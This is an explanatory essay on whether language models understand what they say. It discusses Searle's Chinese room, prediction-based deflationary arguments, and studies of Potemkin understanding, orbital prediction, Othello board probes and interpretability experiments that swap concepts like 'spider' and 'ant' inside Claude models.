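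A trainer could teach a parrot to say "looks green" under electric light. But the parrot and John would differ if the shop installed a lamp that distorted other colours. Once John noticed that the lamp made a red tie look brown, he could doubt his judgements of pink and orange ties too, and take them outside to check. The parrot would need new training for each colour. A thermostat also reverses a fall in temperature, but it does so by heating the room, and it has no earlier judgement to withdraw.

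Finally, researchers can examine a system's internal organisation directly or infer it from the system's mistakes. Suppose two pupils can multiply any two numbers below 100. One has memorised all 9,801 products, and the other has memorised the products of single digits and a method for combining them. If both come to believe that 7 × 8 is 54, the first will still say correctly that 17 × 8 is 136, because she memorised that product separately. The second will say 134, because she works it out from 7 × 8. Her additional mistake is evidence that she is calculating.

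She could calculate the answer without understanding numbers, following the method as blindly as Searle follows his rulebook. We would have more reason to think she understands if she noticed that 17 eights should come to 8 more than 16 eights, saw that her answers didn't fit together, and traced the error to 7 × 8. Memorised responses would be a poor explanation for this combination of inference and error correction.

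Searle would accept such behaviour as a reason to attribute understanding, "pending some reason not to", and he would count finding out that a program produced it as such a reason. For a system made of different materials from ours, he would ask whether it shares the causal powers by which brains produce understanding. He calls this an empirical question, but he does not say which powers they are or how to test for them. If a machine had the same internal organisation as a human speaker and passed all these tests, a functionalist would say it understood, Searle would say its organisation was not enough, and no known experiment would show who was right.

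## What does the argument show about language models?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) As *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

p(text) = p(first word) × p(second word, given the first) × p(third word, given the first two) × …

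Developers train a model by starting with a network of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and having it predict the next word throughout a huge collection of text, mostly written by people. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. Suppose a text reads "The soup was too hot, so she let it cool", and the network gives "cool" a probability of 2%. The adjustment might raise this to 2.1%. After a very large number of adjustments, the network can continue almost any text. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, but it still produces answers one token at a time.

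### Does prediction explain the answers?

A popular argument about language models resembles the one about the amoeba. According to this argument, training has made sensible continuations probable, so a model's ability to predict text explains its sensible answers, and we have no reason to suppose that the model understands them.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) defends a version of this view about reasoning. It argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It also objects to the word "reasoning" because of its connotations in philosophy and psychology, and instead describes the models as "implicit Markov kernels". A Markov kernel is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state. Here the present state is the text so far, and the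 next state is that text plus one more token.

This description fits language models, but it fits too many other systems to be evidence against reasoning. A kernel specifies how probable each next word is, not how the system computes those probabilities. Block's table of conversations has a kernel, and so would a program that drew every conclusion by the rules of logic. A better objection is that transformers compute in the wrong way for reasoning, since this concerns the process. To assess it, we have to know what a particular network computes on a particular task.

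*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises two kinds of argument that try to debunk the idea that language models have minds. The claim in a "superfluity" argument is that successful prediction fully explains a model's apparent assertions, so there is no need to mention beliefs. In an "exclusion" argument, the claim is that the correct explanation is incompatible with understanding. According to one exclusion argument, a system gains understanding if it learns to produce coherent text by living among speakers whose intentions it must grasp to get by, but not if it learns through training in prediction.

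The superfluity argument repeats step 3 of the argument about the amoeba, and it has the same weakness as the claim that physics made Fodor's belief about Tuesday unnecessary. An exclusion argument doesn't rely on parsimony, but it needs its own reason to think the history matters. An exact working copy of a Chinese speaker's brain would never have lived among speakers, so anyone who accepts the exclusion argument has to say that the copy would understand no Chinese, at least at first.

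Critics of both arguments can add that "predicting the next word" describes a task without specifying the process that performs it. Similarly, we can know that natural selection favoured desert ants that got home without knowing whether the ants counted strides or watched the ground go by. A network can continue "Once upon a" just by having met the phrase often, but to continue a story in which a man walks through heavy rain without a hat, it may have to work out that his head is wet. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that only some next-word prediction can be viewed as inference, so we have to examine each task separately.

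We can know that a transformer multiplies large tables of numbers without knowing whether it reasons or represents anything. Some of those multiplications may amount to reasoning or representing, just as some of the activity in a person's brain may amount to a belief.

A known mechanism doesn't make a systematic response any less real. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) defends its findings about patterns in models' writing by comparing them with a thermostat's response to temperature. We can measure and reproduce that response even though we know a metal strip produces it. The paper claims only to have found a reaction and treats cognition as a separate matter.

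### Learning from human text

Unlike a chimpanzee that avoids food a rival can see, a language model has been trained on thousands of stories about people hiding things from one another. We would therefore expect many of its answers to sound human whether or not it understands them.

Suppose we ask a person to define a haiku, and we think she is as likely to understand the concept as not. Perhaps 90% of people who understand it can define it, and only 2% of those who don't. A correct definition should then raise our estimate that she understands from 50% to about 98%. Now suppose we ask a model whose training text contained thousands of definitions of a haiku. If 99% of models that understood the concept would answer correctly, and 90% of models that didn't, a correct definition should raise our estimate from 50% to only about 52%.

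A model's descriptions of its own mind are especially weak evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* gives the example of a model that reports conscious experiences after training on many people's descriptions of theirs. The same applies if it writes "I understand". Pfungst hid the questioner to remove Clever Hans's cues, but a tester can't remove what a model has already learned, so she can only ask about things that the training text is unlikely to have covered.

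This problem weakens the evidence that a model understands, but it is not evidence that the model doesn't understand. A network might become better at predicting stories about rain by representing what rain does. To find out whether it has done so, we need tests on which a network that had only learned to imitate human writing would probably do worse.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

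In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use the concepts they could define. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades made to look like real villages. The researchers assume that people misunderstand concepts in a small number of consistent ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen exam questions can therefore expose most human misunderstandings. The same questions are a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

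The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often made mistakes when they had to use a concept they had just defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Error rate after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 27%, where guessing would give 50% |
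| Generating | Inventing a game in which a certain player has a dominant strategy | 40% |
| Editing | Completing a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

The paper doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1, and reports a classification rate of 0.55 on this scale. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

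The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, ranging from less than 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A person who is wrong about how many syllables a haiku has would still judge her own haiku to be one. The contradictions therefore suggest that some models lacked a single stable concept, even a mistaken one.

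People may not be as consistent as the test assumes. Somebody can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to notice it in a friend's story about a bad marriage. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they say nobody who understood the concept would make. Their reply is reasonable for a missing rhyme, but less convincing for psychological biases, where models classified posts from an internet forum and the correct answers came from experts' judgements. Error rates for people on the same tasks would make the comparison much clearer.

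All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so we can't use its error rates to estimate how often models released in 2026 make these mistakes. For the models tested, the study gives good reason not to infer understanding from a correct definition. If a newer model applied every concept correctly, that reason for doubt would not apply to it, but we would still have to ask how it arrived at its answers.

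### Orbits without gravity

A harder test is whether a system can use what it has learned for a different kind of task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried this with planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very precisely. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a law of gravitation, which applies to much more than orbits:

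force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It learned to predict positions in solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. In these simulations, a planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the path alone would not reveal the size of the force. The researchers therefore included two correct forces from each test system in the further training. The masses stay the same within a system, so a network that had learned Newton's law could work out the other forces from the distances. For example, if the force was 12 units at one distance, it should be 3 units at twice that distance.

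The transformer did not follow this rule. The researchers used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law for all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaved as if it had learned separate shortcuts for separate tasks.

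Kepler's ellipses were enough for the original task, because the researchers left out the planets' small pulls on one another. The transformer could therefore have learned something true and general about orbits without learning about forces. But Vafa and colleagues also gave it other new tasks based on the masses, positions and velocities. It often made similar predictions for physically very different situations, and different predictions for similar ones. This makes it less likely that the transformer had a good general account of orbits and had only missed Newton's law.

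*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the transformer's failure as unclear and investigates it. The network's design probably matters. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law from orbital data after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. The failure therefore can't come from a general limit on what networks can learn from orbits.

Unlike the transformer, which was trained only on coordinates, a language model has Newton's law in its training text. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the paths of planets in five solar systems, along with 10 of the 450 force values for each system, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the instructions called the values "outcomes" without saying that they were forces, so a model that could apply the law might still have failed to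 recognise what the values were. The experiment was also small and used models from 2025.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers can look directly at a network's inner states, whereas they usually have to infer an animal's from its behaviour. A transformer processes text in a series of stages called layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record every number, change any of them, and run the same text again. Physiologists also change an inner state when they inject a hormone into a rat's brain, but they cannot return the rat to the same moment and change only one thing.

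To read a state, researchers often use a probe. They collect activations from many cases in which they already know some fact, and fit a simple formula that predicts the fact from the activations. If the formula also works on new cases, the activations carry information about the fact. But the network may not use that information. You can tell from a warm bonnet that somebody has driven a car recently, although the car does not use the warmth to record its journeys. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

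Kenneth Li and colleagues did both in an experiment published in 2022, using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a network on lists of moves, such as "D3, C5, F6", without giving it the board or the rules. The network learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could use probes to read from its activations which player's disc was on each square. When they changed the activations to match a different board, the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on that board. The network was therefore using something like a board to choose its predictions.

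Vafa and colleagues later found that such networks may keep track of only part of the board. When they trained networks further to output the whole position, the resulting boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had kept enough information to predict moves, which was all that their original training required, but they had also kept other information. After some further training, a transformer that had learned to predict moves could identify which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that had not.

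Full language models are much harder to examine. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the network and used it to trace what Willison (2025) describes as the chain of intermediate steps from a prompt to a response. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented Texas before answering "Austin". The researchers checked such steps by suppressing or adding the relevant activity in the model. According to TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, they also found that the model chose the rhyming word "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it. But the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,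 so we can't assume the model works this way in general.

### From spiders to ants

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took this approach further with newer Claude models. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction, which is a pattern of small changes to the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts to find what each pattern generally disposes the model to say. They could then see which words a model was disposed to say at each layer, including words that never appeared in its answer.

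One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else alone. If the activations were just three numbers, for "spider", "ant" and everything else, the swap would change (5, 1, 7) to (1, 5, 7). After the swap, the model's top answer was "6", the number of legs on an ant.

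They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The exchange produced the answer they expected in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether exchanging "spider" for "ant" inserts the new answer directly, with no intermediate step, which could happen if the direction for "spider" includes some of the direction for "8". For comparison, they also exchanged the answers themselves. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

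Anthropic invited outside researchers to assess the work, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) contains their responses. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. He also considered another explanation, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might link champagne to a general "Frenchness" and combine this with "capital city" to reach "Paris", without first identifying France. If so, exchanging France should work about as well as exchanging Paris at the same layers. Nanda thinks the difference in timing between the two exchanges makes this explanation unlikely, although they did work about equally well on some prompts he examined. Some apparent chains of reasoning may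 therefore involve only one step.

### One state, several answers

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one state could affect several responses, as thirst does in a rat. They exchanged France for China in prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent. The same change made the model give the correct answer for China each time. Sober had to look for a common cause in the correlations between a chimpanzee's choices, but these researchers could alter the proposed cause and watch several responses change.

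The exchange worked less reliably in a wider test. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original concept's direction had been only weakly active, so the model may have represented those concepts in some other way.

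The researchers also found tasks that did not depend on these states. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using such states, it could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

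A sceptic can therefore leave these states out of an explanation of how the model continues a Spanish passage, just as we can leave out a fielder's belief about where a ball will land. The model must still register somewhere that the passage is in Spanish. But we need the state that the researchers changed to explain why the model names García Márquez. Saying only that the model predicts the next word would not explain why changing that state affects which author it names and leaves the Spanish prose intact.

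### Is the state about spiders?

Even a state that causes the right answers may not represent anything. But if we say that the altered model is treating the web-spinning animal as an ant, we can explain why it gives the wrong number of legs. If we say that it is treating France as China, we can explain its mistakes about a capital, a language and a continent together. Describing the behaviour as error explains more here than it did for the amoeba. The case for representation would be stronger with evidence from mistakes that researchers did not cause, for example if an unaltered model sometimes answered "6" and the direction for "ant" was usually active when it did.

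The state could also be about the word "spider" rather than the animal, since Gurnee and colleagues found it by looking for what makes a model likely to produce that word. The model learned to connect "spider" with "8" mainly from text, but people learn a great deal from text too. Someone who has only read about giant squid can have beliefs about squid, and not just about the word. Defenders of the model can argue from this comparison that learning from text doesn't prevent a state from being about the world. Their opponents can reply that the reader already understood words like "sea" and "animal" partly through her senses. Changing more activations would not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that the state causes the answer.

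Searle could accept all these results and say that researchers had found some of the rules a program follows to manipulate symbols. The link from "spider" to "8" would matter more to Brandom because it looks like an inference, but the experiment gives no evidence that a model can commit itself to a claim. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see close parallels between these states and conscious access in humans, which makes information available for report and flexible reasoning. They still advise caution, partly because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its own past.

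The method also doesn't show how concepts fit together, which is essential to most thoughts. It only lists the active concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". It could produce the same list for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". A model that can answer questions about who loves whom must record the difference somewhere, but researchers would need another method to find it.
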